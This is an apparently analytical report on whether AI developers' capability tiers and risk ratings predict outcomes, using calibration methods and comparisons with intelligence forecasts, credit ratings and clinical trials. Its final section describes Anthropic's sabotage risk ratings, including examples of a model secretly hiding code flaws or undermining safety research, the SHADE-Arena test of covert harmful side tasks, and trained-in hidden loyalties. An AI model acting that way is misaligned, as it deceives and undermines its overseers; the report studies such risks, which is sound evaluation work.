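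A convincing study would fit the equation with and without the tier, then test which version better predicts results for models left out of the fitting. Testing on left-out models is necessary because adding a variable always improves the fit to the data used to estimate the equation.

The present record is far too small for this analysis. If tier and date have a correlation of 0.95, estimating c with a given precision takes about ten times as many models, or 1/(1 − 0.95²), as it would if they were uncorrelated. And when every Critical model succeeds and every other model fails, as in Zero Energy, the best-fitting value of c is infinite, so the analyst needs a method that limits extreme estimates.

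Even if c is zero, a tier can still tell a company's customers something about a model's danger if they have never heard of the Epoch index. But a regulator who already knew the model's score on the index would learn nothing more from the tier, and might reasonably ask what the developer's own assessment had added.

### Cyber tests against biology tests

Comparing two risk areas across the same pair of models also helps show whether a higher tier reflects more than general progress. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the cyber tier from High to Critical but left the biology tier at High. If the tiers are informative about each area specifically, outside testers should find a larger gain in cybersecurity than in biology. The table uses results from Irregular and SecureBio that OpenAI included in the Astra system card.

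| Outside test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, challenges solved | 15% | 38% |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| WCB, another biology test | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| ReproBAIT, rebuilding biology AI models from papers | 69% | 83% |

Success rates more than doubled on both cyber tests. Astra did no better than its predecessor on two of the three biology tests. It improved on the third, ReproBAIT, but that test requires long stretches of independent computer work, so general skill with software may explain the improvement. SecureBio also found that Astra was the first model it had tested that could design plausible proteins within the limits on time and computing power.

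This is the best sign so far that OpenAI's tiers reflect more than the passage of time, since both sets of tests compare the same two models. However, OpenAI used Irregular's results in its assessment of Astra's cyber abilities, so they are not an independent check on the rating. The comparison also covers only one pair of models. In a fairer test, the developer would record the tiers first, and outside testers would then run cyber and biology tests that the developer had not seen.

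Models in the same tier can also have very different results. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High, but GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 of its 10 challenges at least once. Astra, rated Critical, solved 9. If the challenges stayed the same, the gap between the two High models was wider than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### Different tiers on the same day

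Comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6.2 Sol removes the effect of date. The two had the same tiers in cybersecurity and biology, as Mowshowitz records, but only Astra was rated High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI's rating therefore implies that Astra should do better than Sol on new research tasks set by outsiders.

A win for Astra on research tasks would not be enough to show that the self-improvement tier added information, because Astra may be the stronger model at everything. The testers should also compare the two models on cyber tasks, where OpenAI gave them the same tier. If Astra led by a wide margin on research and a narrow one on cybersecurity, the self-improvement tier would have added information about research ability in particular. Equal leads would suggest that the tier reflected general ability. The leads would need to be measured on a common scale, such as the length of task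 each model can complete, because ten percentage points may mean much more on one test than on another.

No outside tester appears to have published such a comparison. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under different safety levels in May 2025, are a second pair, although Anthropic chose the stricter level for Opus as a precaution. Random labels would put one pair in the right order half the time. At least five pairs, all in the right order, are needed to bring the probability of that happening by chance below 5 per cent (1 in 32).

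## Do stated likelihoods match how often events occur?

One forecast can't show whether a developer is well calibrated, because an event with an 80 per cent chance doesn't happen one time in five. A test needs many forecasts, each with a probability and a known outcome. AI developers have not published such a set of forecasts for their capability thresholds, so the best examples of the method come from weather forecasting and intelligence analysis.

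### Group, count and compare

The tester groups forecasts that gave about the same probability, then compares that probability with the share of events in the group that happened. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example from 1920 with 123 rain forecasts. Fifteen gave a 40 to 49 per cent chance of rain, and it rained after eight of them (53 per cent), so these forecasts were slightly too low.

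A reliability diagram plots such results, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. Calibrated forecasts lie close to the diagonal. Events happened more often than forecast at points above the diagonal and less often at points below it.

The method also works for forecasts in words, if someone first turns the words into numbers. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012), Lehner, Michelson and colleagues asked several readers what probability 14 published documents on international politics, including two American National Intelligence Estimates, implied for each event, and averaged the answers. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened, and reached a verdict on 187 of them. The table shows six of the ten probability levels.

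| Probability implied by the text | Events | Happened | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 1 | 8% | 0–36% |
| 20% | 7 | 4 | 57% | 18–90% |
| 50% | 13 | 3 | 23% | 5–54% |
| 70% | 29 | 17 | 59% | 39–76% |
| 80% | 34 | 29 | 85% | 69–95% |
| 90% | 51 | 41 | 80% | 67–90% |

The last column gives exact binomial intervals, which show the true rates consistent with each count. At the 80 per cent level, 29 of 34 events happened. The interval runs from 69 to 95 per cent because a true rate of 69 per cent would give only a 2.5 per cent chance of 29 or more events, and a true rate of 95 per cent would give only a 2.5 per cent chance of 29 or fewer.

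All six intervals include the stated probability, so no group is clearly miscalibrated. This is weak evidence of calibration for the smaller groups, because their intervals are wide. The interval for the 20 per cent group also includes 85 per cent.

The result can depend on how the forecasts are grouped. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) divided one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, into 9, 10 and 11 equal ranges and got three very different diagrams. A tester should therefore fix the groups before looking at the outcomes. This is easier when developers use a short list of words, because each word can be its own group.

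### The Brier score and its three parts

A single number for accuracy makes it easier to compare forecasters. The most common one comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, written at the US Weather Bureau. Code each outcome y as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome:

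B = (1/n) Σ(p − y)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Forecasters can expect to score best when they state the probability they really believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating.

The score splits into three parts:

B = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Let n_k be the number of forecasts in group k, p_k their stated probability, f_k the share of their events that happened, and f the share across all groups, which is the base rate. Then

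reliability = (1/n) Σ n_k(p_k − f_k)²

resolution = (1/n) Σ n_k(f_k − f)²

uncertainty = f(1 − f)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name a lower value is better. Resolution measures discrimination and is high when events happen much more often in some groups than in others. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen and is largest when half of them do.

For the 187 events that Lehner and colleagues scored, with probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, reliability is 0.018, resolution 0.059 and uncertainty 0.237, which gives a Brier score of 0.196. This is somewhat better than the 0.237 that would result from giving every event the base rate of 61 per cent. Resolution may be low partly because of what the analysts chose to write about. Lehner and colleagues point out that such documents mostly discuss events that are likely but not obvious, and 61 per cent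 of the forecasts were between 0.7 and 0.9.

A forecaster can have useful information and still score badly. In the Niamey data, the rain forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always stating the base rate. They had better resolution than two of the three rival methods but scored badly because they were poorly calibrated. For example, it rained only 12.5 per cent of the time after forecasts of about 17 to 38 per cent. A reader who knew this record could correct the forecasts and benefit from them.

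Poor resolution, the failure to distinguish more likely events from less likely ones, cannot be fixed this way. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, give the example of two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90 per cent chance of the event and the other with 10 per cent. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.25, while one who can tell the two kinds apart would score 0.09 (lower is better). Adjusting the constant 50 per cent cannot close that gap, because both kinds of case would still get the same forecast.

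### Five forecasts called "likely"

The AI forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI systems would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. She gave each about an 80 per cent chance and expected to be right about four of them.

Suppose a developer makes five forecasts at 80 per cent and exactly four come true. Each correct forecast adds (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, and the wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64:

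B = (4 × 0.04 + 0.64)/5 = 0.16

The developer gave all five events a probability of 80 per cent, and four of them happened, so the reliability term is zero, its best possible value. Resolution is also zero, because the developer gave the event that did not happen the same probability as the others. The score therefore equals the uncertainty term, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the same as for a forecast that always states the base rate.

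Even the perfect calibration could be luck. The exact interval for four out of five runs from 28 to 99 per cent.

If the developer had written "likely" instead of "80 per cent", the score would depend on how the tester read the word.

| Reading of "likely" | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

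Interpreting the words differently changes only the reliability column. Resolution stays the same as long as different words remain in separate groups, so a tester can measure it without knowing what the words mean.

When a word's meaning is unclear, the tester should report the lowest and highest scores over all plausible readings. In this example, a reading of p gives a score of 0.16 + (p − 0.8)². The scores range from 0.16 to 0.22 on the American intelligence scale (55 to 80 per cent) and from 0.16 to 0.20 on the climate panel's (66 to 100 per cent). Lehner and colleagues cite an older study in which people read the word as anything from 30 to 80 per cent. A reading of 30 per cent would give a score of 0.41.

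These ranges assume that "likely" meant the same thing all five times, which is reasonable if one developer wrote all the forecasts. If five companies wrote them, each may have meant something different. Within the intelligence range, the worst score is 0.29, if the four correct forecasts meant 55 per cent and the wrong one meant 80 per cent. The best is 0.09, if the correct forecasts meant 80 per cent and the wrong one meant 55 per cent. A tester should call one developer more accurate than another only if that holds under every plausible reading.

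### Which reference is fair?

A Brier score of 0.16 may be good or bad, depending on how hard the events were to forecast. The skill score compares it with the score of a reference forecast for the same events:

skill = 1 − B/B_ref

A skill of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the reference, and a negative value means they were worse. With their own base rate as the reference, the intelligence documents had a skill of 1 − 0.196/0.237, or 0.17. For the five forecasts at 80 per cent, skill depends heavily on which reference is used. The trend line's 70 per cent is invented.

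| Reference forecast | Probability for each event | Reference score | Developer's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of the same five events | 80% | 0.16 | 0 |
| Trend line | 70% | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Even odds | 50% | 0.25 | 0.36 |

A baseline that gives every event a 50% chance is too easy for a developer's forecasts to beat when most thresholds get crossed. The base rate of the same events is too strict a baseline for a small set, since nobody knew that rate when the developer made its forecasts. A base rate from earlier years would be fairer, but developers have announced so few crossings that there is hardly enough data to calculate one.

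A trend line is a better minimum standard for developers' forecasts. Anyone can extend a line through past test scores, so a developer whose forecasts are no more accurate than that line has added nothing from its inside knowledge. Before the forecast period begins, the tester should set the score that corresponds to the threshold.

The third option is an outside panel, and one has already made forecasts about OpenAI's tiers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results of a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, gave probabilities for 2025. OpenAI then used an older scale with four levels. The median forecasts were 60 per cent that cybersecurity would rise from Low to Medium, 65 per cent that model autonomy would do so, and 30 per cent that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would rise from Medium to High. The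 survey's organisers judged that all three happened. The panel's Brier score is therefore

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²)/3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than even odds. However, OpenAI's High ratings in biology that year appear to have been precautionary. If the question had required a finding that a model met the threshold, the answer for biology would have been no, and the panel's score would have been 0.12. The rule for settling one question out of three cut the score by more than half.

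Different panels can also disagree. The survey's median was 40 per cent for a rise to High in persuasion. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *OpenAI flags high AI persuasion risk by 2025* shows a 15 per cent chance that OpenAI would report a High rating by 31 December 2025, although the two forecasts may date from different months. The question had the event, date, source and probability needed for scoring. But OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and the survey's organisers left their version unresolved.

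The fairest comparison would use a panel that gives its probabilities on the day of the developer's statement. The panel could forecast before and after reading the system card. If its second forecasts were no more accurate, the developer's statement had not given it useful information. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, which compares intelligence reports with a prediction market, found in a similar test that reading the reports did not, on average, make readers more accurate.

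### Forecasts that cover several tiers

A developer could also state a probability for each tier its next model might reach. The ranked probability score suits these forecasts because it gives partial credit for probability placed on tiers near the correct one. Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities and the model turns out to be Critical.

| | Below High | High | Critical | Ranked probability score |
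|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.65 |
| Forecaster B | 70% | 10% | 20% | 1.13 |

Both forecasters gave Critical, the actual result, a 20 per cent chance, but A expected High, one tier away, while B expected a model below High. The score adds the squared errors on two yes-or-no questions, whether the model reaches at least High and whether it reaches Critical. A scores (0.9 − 1)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 0.65 and B scores (0.3 − 1)² + (0.2 − 1)² = 1.13, where lower is better. If the tester instead added the squared errors for each of the three tiers, as in the usual extension of the Brier score, both would score 1.14, even though A's forecast was closer.

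Checking calibration is harder with several tiers than with a single event. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) shows that many definitions of calibration agree for yes-or-no events but differ when there are more categories, and that the strictest definition is then very hard to check. A practical compromise is to draw one reliability diagram for "at least High" and another for "Critical".

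### Fitting a frequency to each tier

Most developers publish a risk tier without a probability. A tester can still use isotonic regression to estimate how often models in each tier turn out to have a dangerous ability, assuming only that the frequency doesn't fall as the tier rises. In the invented example below, a developer has ten models in each of four tiers, and outside testers later check each model for the same ability.

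| Tier | Models with the ability | Observed frequency | Fitted frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1 of 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 35% |
| 3 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 35% |
| 4 (highest) | 8 of 10 | 80% | 80% |

Tiers 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method pools them. Together, 7 of their 20 models have the ability, so both tiers get a figure of 35 per cent. If that figure had been lower than tier 1's, the method would have pooled tier 1 as well, and so on until the order was right. The equal figures mean that these data provide no evidence that tier 3 is more dangerous than tier 2.

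Dimitriadis and colleagues build reliability diagrams this way and call the approach CORP. It derives the groups from the data, which removes the problem they found with the Niamey diagrams. They also use the fitted frequencies to split a Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. In the example, 16 of the 40 models had the ability, so uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Discrimination, calculated like resolution but with the fitted frequencies, is about 0.064. Because this term cannot be negative, even random tiers would usually appear to discriminate a little, so showing that the result is more than luck requires a permutation test.

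Miscalibration is the difference between the score of the developer's probabilities and the score of the fitted probabilities. It can't be calculated for these tiers because the developer gave no probabilities. It can't be calculated for real tiers either, because developers don't give a figure for how likely they are to be right.

Say eight of the ten models in a developer's top tier turn out to have the ability. A critic who thinks the top tier should mean at least a 95 per cent chance can fairly call the developer overconfident only if the developer accepted that meaning before the results came in. The observed rate of 80 per cent is a more useful guide to the next model in the tier than the critic's 95 per cent, although with only ten models its exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 44 to 97 per cent.

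### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Suppose a developer says 60 per cent every time, but the true rate is 80 per cent. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of independent forecasts needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the error is roughly

n = [(1.96√(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84√(0.8 × 0.2))/(0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 42

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of detection. Detecting a smaller error takes far more forecasts, about 152 to tell a true rate of 80 per cent from a stated 70 per cent. Five forecasts are too few to detect even the larger error, because if a developer's stated 60 per cent were exactly right, all five events would still happen about 8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵).

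The public record has far fewer than 42 independent cases. The seven threshold forecasts from 2025 included no numerical probabilities, so strictly none can be scored. If a tester assigned probabilities to the developers' words, there would be at most four independent cases, one for each threshold. At four new thresholds a year, it would take more than ten years to collect 42, and the frameworks would probably change several times in that period.

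Developers could build a track record much faster by forecasting test results as well as threshold crossings. Before evaluating a new model, a company could state the probability that the model will exceed each of 15 warning scores. Three models would then produce 45 forecasts. These would provide less evidence than 45 independent forecasts, because a model that is stronger than expected will tend to exceed several warning scores at once. But they would give outsiders their first numerical evidence of how well a developer judges its own models.

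## How other fields have tested graded risk statements

Other fields have far longer records of graded judgements than AI developers do. Researchers have compared the forecasts of intelligence analysts and of scientists running clinical trials with what later happened, and credit rating agencies publish how often borrowers in each grade default. A developer can learn from these fields what a usable record requires, but not whether its own ratings are too alarming or too reassuring, because the errors run in different directions across these fields.

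### 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts

For nearly seven years, analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government attached numbers to their forecasts. An analyst might describe a war in the next six months as "very unlikely" and add "1/10" in the internal version of the report, but the number would not appear in the finished version.

For *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) collected the forecasts that 15 of these analysts made between March 2005 and December 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged whether the events had happened. To check their consistency, both judged the same 50 forecasts, and they agreed on 90 per cent.

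The Canadian analysts' forecasts distinguished very well between events that happened and events that did not, with an AUC of 0.94. Their Brier score was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the base rate, which gives a skill score of 0.69. The intelligence documents in the previous section had a skill score of only 0.17, but readers had to infer those probabilities from the text, while the Canadian analysts wrote theirs down.

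The analysts' main error was underconfidence. Events they thought likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they thought unlikely happened less often. Mandel and Barnes found that they could correct most of this by raising the odds of each forecast to the power 2.2. For example, a forecast of 75 per cent, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11 to 1, or 92 per cent. This reduced the typical gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they chose 2.2 using the same forecasts, so the correction would probably work less well on new ones.

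Analysts were more underconfident about harder forecasts and about those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that they were cautious because they had to defend their judgements to managers and sceptical readers. AI developers face similar scrutiny when they rate a serious danger, but they also have a commercial reason to play it down.

The study leaves out many of the vaguest forecasts. About 16 per cent had no numerical probability because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with numbers, about 20 per cent had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. Treating every forecast without a number as a 50 per cent probability raises the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good. The same exclusions would remove far more of the AI record, since none of the threshold forecasts from 2025 had a numerical probability.

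### Officials who were too sure

A larger study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), found the opposite error, overconfidence. It surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials at four defence colleges, mostly from NATO countries and their partners. Each participant judged 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true. Statements given a 90 per cent chance were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those given a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time.

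Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 per cent every time. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of this knowledge. The pattern was the same for facts and forecasts, and for answers in words and in numbers.

Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. The officials answered a survey quickly and alone, on questions someone else had chosen. The analysts wrote about their own subjects, and their managers reviewed the drafts. Other studies Friedman reviews also found mixed results. American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and then improved, while 99 forecasts by American analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

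A correction that helps one group can therefore harm another. Friedman showed randomly selected officials how overconfident earlier groups had been. They read this for an average of two minutes, and their Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better). The same advice would probably have made the Canadian analysts less accurate, because they were already underconfident. A system card is more like an intelligence report than a quick survey, but that is a weak reason to expect a company to be underconfident when it rates its own product.

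Friedman also found that the wording of a question affects the answer. Some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. Across 280 such pairs of questions, the two average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100. A company's safety advisers might likewise give a higher probability of danger if asked whether a model is above a threshold than if asked whether it is below. A developer could test this by asking half of them each question and comparing the answers.

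### What coarse labels cost

The Canadian analysts' readers saw only words, which are less precise than percentages. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) estimated how much accuracy this kind of rounding loses. They took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics, in which 1,832 people answered 380 questions in percentages. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a wider range and recalculated the Brier scores.

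| Scale after rounding | Average worsening, all forecasters | Average worsening, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases (ICD 203) | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Three levels (low, medium, high) | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two levels (probably true, probably false) | 31.4% | 562% |

Superforecasters are the 2 per cent of forecasters who did best each year. Their percentage losses look very large partly because their scores were so close to zero. If someone gives an event a 98 per cent chance and it happens, the score is 0.02², or 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 83 per cent, the middle of the top third, raises the score to about 0.028, which is 70 times as high but still good. The median superforecaster loss with two levels was 142 per cent, far below the average.

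If OpenAI privately estimates the chance that a model is above the High threshold but publishes only "High" or "below High", it is using a two-level scale. The loss of accuracy may differ from that in the tournament, where questions usually closed within a few months and forecasters never chose words themselves. But converting forecasts to seven defined phrases reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent for forecasters overall, so a developer that dislikes publishing exact percentages could use a short list of defined phrases and lose very little accuracy.

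### Default rates by credit grade

Credit ratings are the longest-running record of this kind. A rating agency grades the risk that a company will fail to repay its debts, from AAA for the lowest risk to C for just above default. S&P Global's *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (2025) covers 44 years and more than 3,500 defaults. The table shows the percentage of companies in each grade that defaulted within a year.

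| Grade at start of year | Average, 1981–2024 | Lowest year | Highest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| AA | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| A | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.38% |
| BBB | 0.14% | 0.00% | 0.99% |
| BB | 0.56% | 0.00% | 4.24% |
| B | 2.93% | 0.25% | 13.84% |
| CCC/C | 26.12% | 0.00% | 49.46% |

Average default rates rise with every step down the scale, and B companies defaulted more often than BB companies in 43 of the 44 years. S&P uses the Gini ratio, which is twice the AUC minus one, to measure how well its ratings separate companies that default from those that don't. The one-year Gini ratio averages 82.9 per cent, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.91. Over seven years the AUC falls to about 0.85, because companies change after the agency rates them. A test of AI ratings should also record how long after the rating each result arrived.

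However, a grade does not stand for a fixed probability. If 1,000 B-rated companies each independently had a 2.93 per cent chance of default, the yearly default rate would stay between about 1.9 and 4.0 per cent in 95 years out of 100. The actual rate ranged from 0.25 per cent in 2007 to 13.84 per cent in 1991, because a recession hurts many companies at once. S&P Global describes its ratings as a rank ordering of default risk, so a high default rate among B-rated companies does not refute the ratings if lower-rated companies default even more often.

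S&P scores its own ratings, as AI developers do, but outsiders can see a missed payment much more easily than a model's dangerous ability. S&P still has to use judgement in deciding which distressed exchanges count as defaults. These deals, in which a struggling company gives investors materially less than it had promised, made up 59 per cent of the defaults in 2024.

Banks are a closer parallel to AI developers, because many grade their own borrowers and must hold more capital when the grades are worse. Under the international Basel rules, these banks must estimate a probability of default for each grade and regularly compare it with the actual default rate, and regulators review their methods. This tests whether the probabilities are calibrated, as well as whether borrowers with worse grades default more often.

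### The same grade for a new kind of asset

A good record of rating one kind of borrower does not guarantee a good record with another. In structured finance, a bank or other firm pools many loans, such as mortgages, and sells securities that pay out from the pool. The safest securities are paid first, so they can get an AAA rating even when the individual loans are risky, as long as too many loans don't default together. Many did default together when American house prices fell before and during the 2008 financial crisis.

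S&P Global Ratings reports that, on average, 0.34 per cent of companies rated AAA defaulted within five years. The average for structured securities with the same rating was 3.49 per cent, about ten times as high. These averages cover several decades, so they don't show how often securities rated just before the financial crisis defaulted. The structured figure also counts only one AAA security from each deal.

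In both markets, S&P found that lower grades generally had higher default rates. KBRA, a rival agency, found the same general pattern in its own ratings from 2011 to 2025. Investors could still learn something by comparing the grades of two structured securities, but they would have badly underestimated the risk if they assumed that a AAA-rated security was as safe as a AAA-rated company.

Even if later tests showed that OpenAI's High rating was reliable in cybersecurity, that would be weak evidence about its High rating in biology, where the threat, tests and expert advisers are different. Even within one category, a rating method built for chatbots may miss dangers that appear only when many AI agents work together. A study of AI ratings should therefore report results separately for each risk category and kind of system before combining any of them.

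### Scientists who forecast their own trials

Like AI developers, scientists who lead clinical trials know more about their own projects than outsiders do and want those projects to succeed. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compares the scientists' forecasts with the results of their trials.

| Goal | Average forecast | Trials that achieved it | Brier score |
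|---|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant main result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 |
| Recruiting enough patients | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 |

The scientists' predictions of the trials' main results had an AUC of 0.77, so they had some idea of which trials would succeed. But they were so optimistic that they scored no better than someone who always said 50 per cent. They did worst at predicting whether trials would finish on time, scoring 0.52, where lower is better. Always stating a base rate would have scored 0.14.

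Optimism could bias an AI developer's ratings in either direction. A company that is proud of its model may overrate its capabilities, which would push capability tiers up, while one that is proud of its safeguards may underrate the remaining danger. The trial results suggest being most sceptical when a company predicts that its own work will go to plan, for example that a new filter will be ready before a model needs it.

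### Weather forecasts and a whaling quota

Weather forecasters get results within days, which makes their errors easier to find and correct. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014) describes how major weather agencies began running sets of slightly different simulations in 1992 to estimate the probability of each outcome. The probabilities were usually poorly calibrated, so the agencies made little use of them in public forecasts. Statisticians then developed methods to correct the probabilities. In experiments that Raftery reviews, calibrated probabilities helped people make better decisions and increased their trust in the forecasts.

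The wording of a risk statement also has to match the decision it informs. In one experiment, people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when told the probability of winds above that speed, and many more when told the probability of winds below it, although each number implies the other. A regulator deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should therefore ask for the probability that the model is above the threshold for them.

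Raftery's work on whaling shows how a regulator can use such a probability without agreeing on costs. The International Whaling Commission had to set a quota for Inuit hunters without letting the bowhead whale population fall. Its scientists had run a population model with high, medium and low assumptions until 1991, when they rejected this method because the resulting range had no probability attached. Raftery and his colleagues instead estimated a full probability distribution for the number of whales that hunters could take without causing a decline. The commission set the quota slightly below the 5th percentile, so the estimated risk of a decline was at most 5 per cent.

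The scientists did not think anyone could agree on how to weigh the harm of killing a whale against the benefit to an Inuit community. A fixed limit avoided that argument but still implied a weighting. Under the rule for precautions given earlier, a 5 per cent cut-off treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a needless safeguard. The whale population grew substantially over the next ten years. This is consistent with the estimate, but the population would also have grown if the quota had been far too cautious.

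### Which conditions AI ratings meet

AI risk ratings have some outside testing, but otherwise fall well short of the conditions that made the Canadian and credit studies possible.

| Condition | Canadian forecasts | Corporate credit ratings | AI risk ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cases | 1,514 in under seven years | More than 3,500 defaults in 44 years | Seven threshold forecasts from 2025, covering four thresholds |
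| Stable definitions | One numerical scale | The same letter grades throughout | OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their scales |
| Outcomes recorded by someone else | Yes, by two outside experts | Partly, since most defaults are visible but S&P makes the count | Partly, since outsiders test models but developers decide whether they meet a threshold |
| Feedback to the forecaster | Not systematic | Yearly default tables | Some test results, but no scores for past ratings |

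The shortage of cases comes partly from what developers choose to record. The Canadian analysts put numbers on minor forecasts as well as major ones, so on average they produced 42 scorable forecasts about every ten weeks, roughly the number needed to detect a large calibration error. An AI developer that forecast its own test results this way would not have to publish the numbers, but it should give an outside body a dated copy so nobody could change them later.

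Feedback seems less essential than the other conditions for making good forecasts, since the Canadian analysts did well without systematic feedback on their accuracy. But without it, they had no way to discover that they were underconfident. Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations still don't track their accuracy, so AI developers are not unusual in this respect.

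Independent outcomes are the hardest condition for a developer to meet by itself. A lender can see that a borrower has missed a payment without relying on the rating agency. Outsiders can test whether an unreleased AI model has crossed a threshold and publish the results only if the company gives them access to the model, enough computing power to test it properly, and permission to publish.

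## Ratings of "very low" risk

A company that rates the risk of catastrophe as "very low" may go decades without an outcome to compare with its rating. Anthropic's residual-risk ratings can still be examined, because the company has published them since October 2025, changed several of them, and let METR review the arguments behind them.

### From the pilot report to August 2026

In its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) judged that its model Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" sabotage risk. Sabotage risk here means the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developer's wishes, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a flaw in code that a future model will run on, or secretly undermine safety research.

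The rating depended on the model's limited abilities, its apparent lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that Anthropic admitted were incomplete. Anthropic warned that weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially. It gave no probability because its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a number.

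Some of the evidence came from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a harmless task while secretly carrying out a harmful one. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing, it could not avoid mentioning the secret task, which made it easy to catch. But Anthropic was not highly confident that it had brought out the model's best performance.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same sabotage rating and published its first full Risk Report, which covers four dangers.

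| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model (in August, "misalignment in high-stakes settings") | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research and development | Very low | Low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Apparently unchanged |

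The February ratings are from Anthropic's summary table, and the August rating for known weapons is from Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts only two increases and lists automated research as staying at "low", although the February table rates it "very low". The confusion may come from a sentence below that table, in which Anthropic sums up all four risks as "low".

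The sabotage rating had begun to rise in April, when Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model than Opus 4.6, at "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic had also found errors in its own work, which it considered tolerable for a model of that ability but not for more capable ones. It believed it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep the risks low.

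In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low". Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company believed its arguments still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. He agrees with the choice and points out that the overall risk cannot be below "low", because one of the report's premises already assigns a "low" risk to deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden loyalty that someone trains into a model.

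Uncertainty about whether an argument is sound can by itself raise a risk rating substantially. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5 per cent if it has a serious flaw. For the same argument, the overall risk is about 0.2 per cent if the chance of a flaw is 2 per cent, and about 1.1 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent. When a risk is thought to be very low, most of it may come from the chance that the assessor has made a mistake.

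### METR agreed with the ratings more than with the arguments

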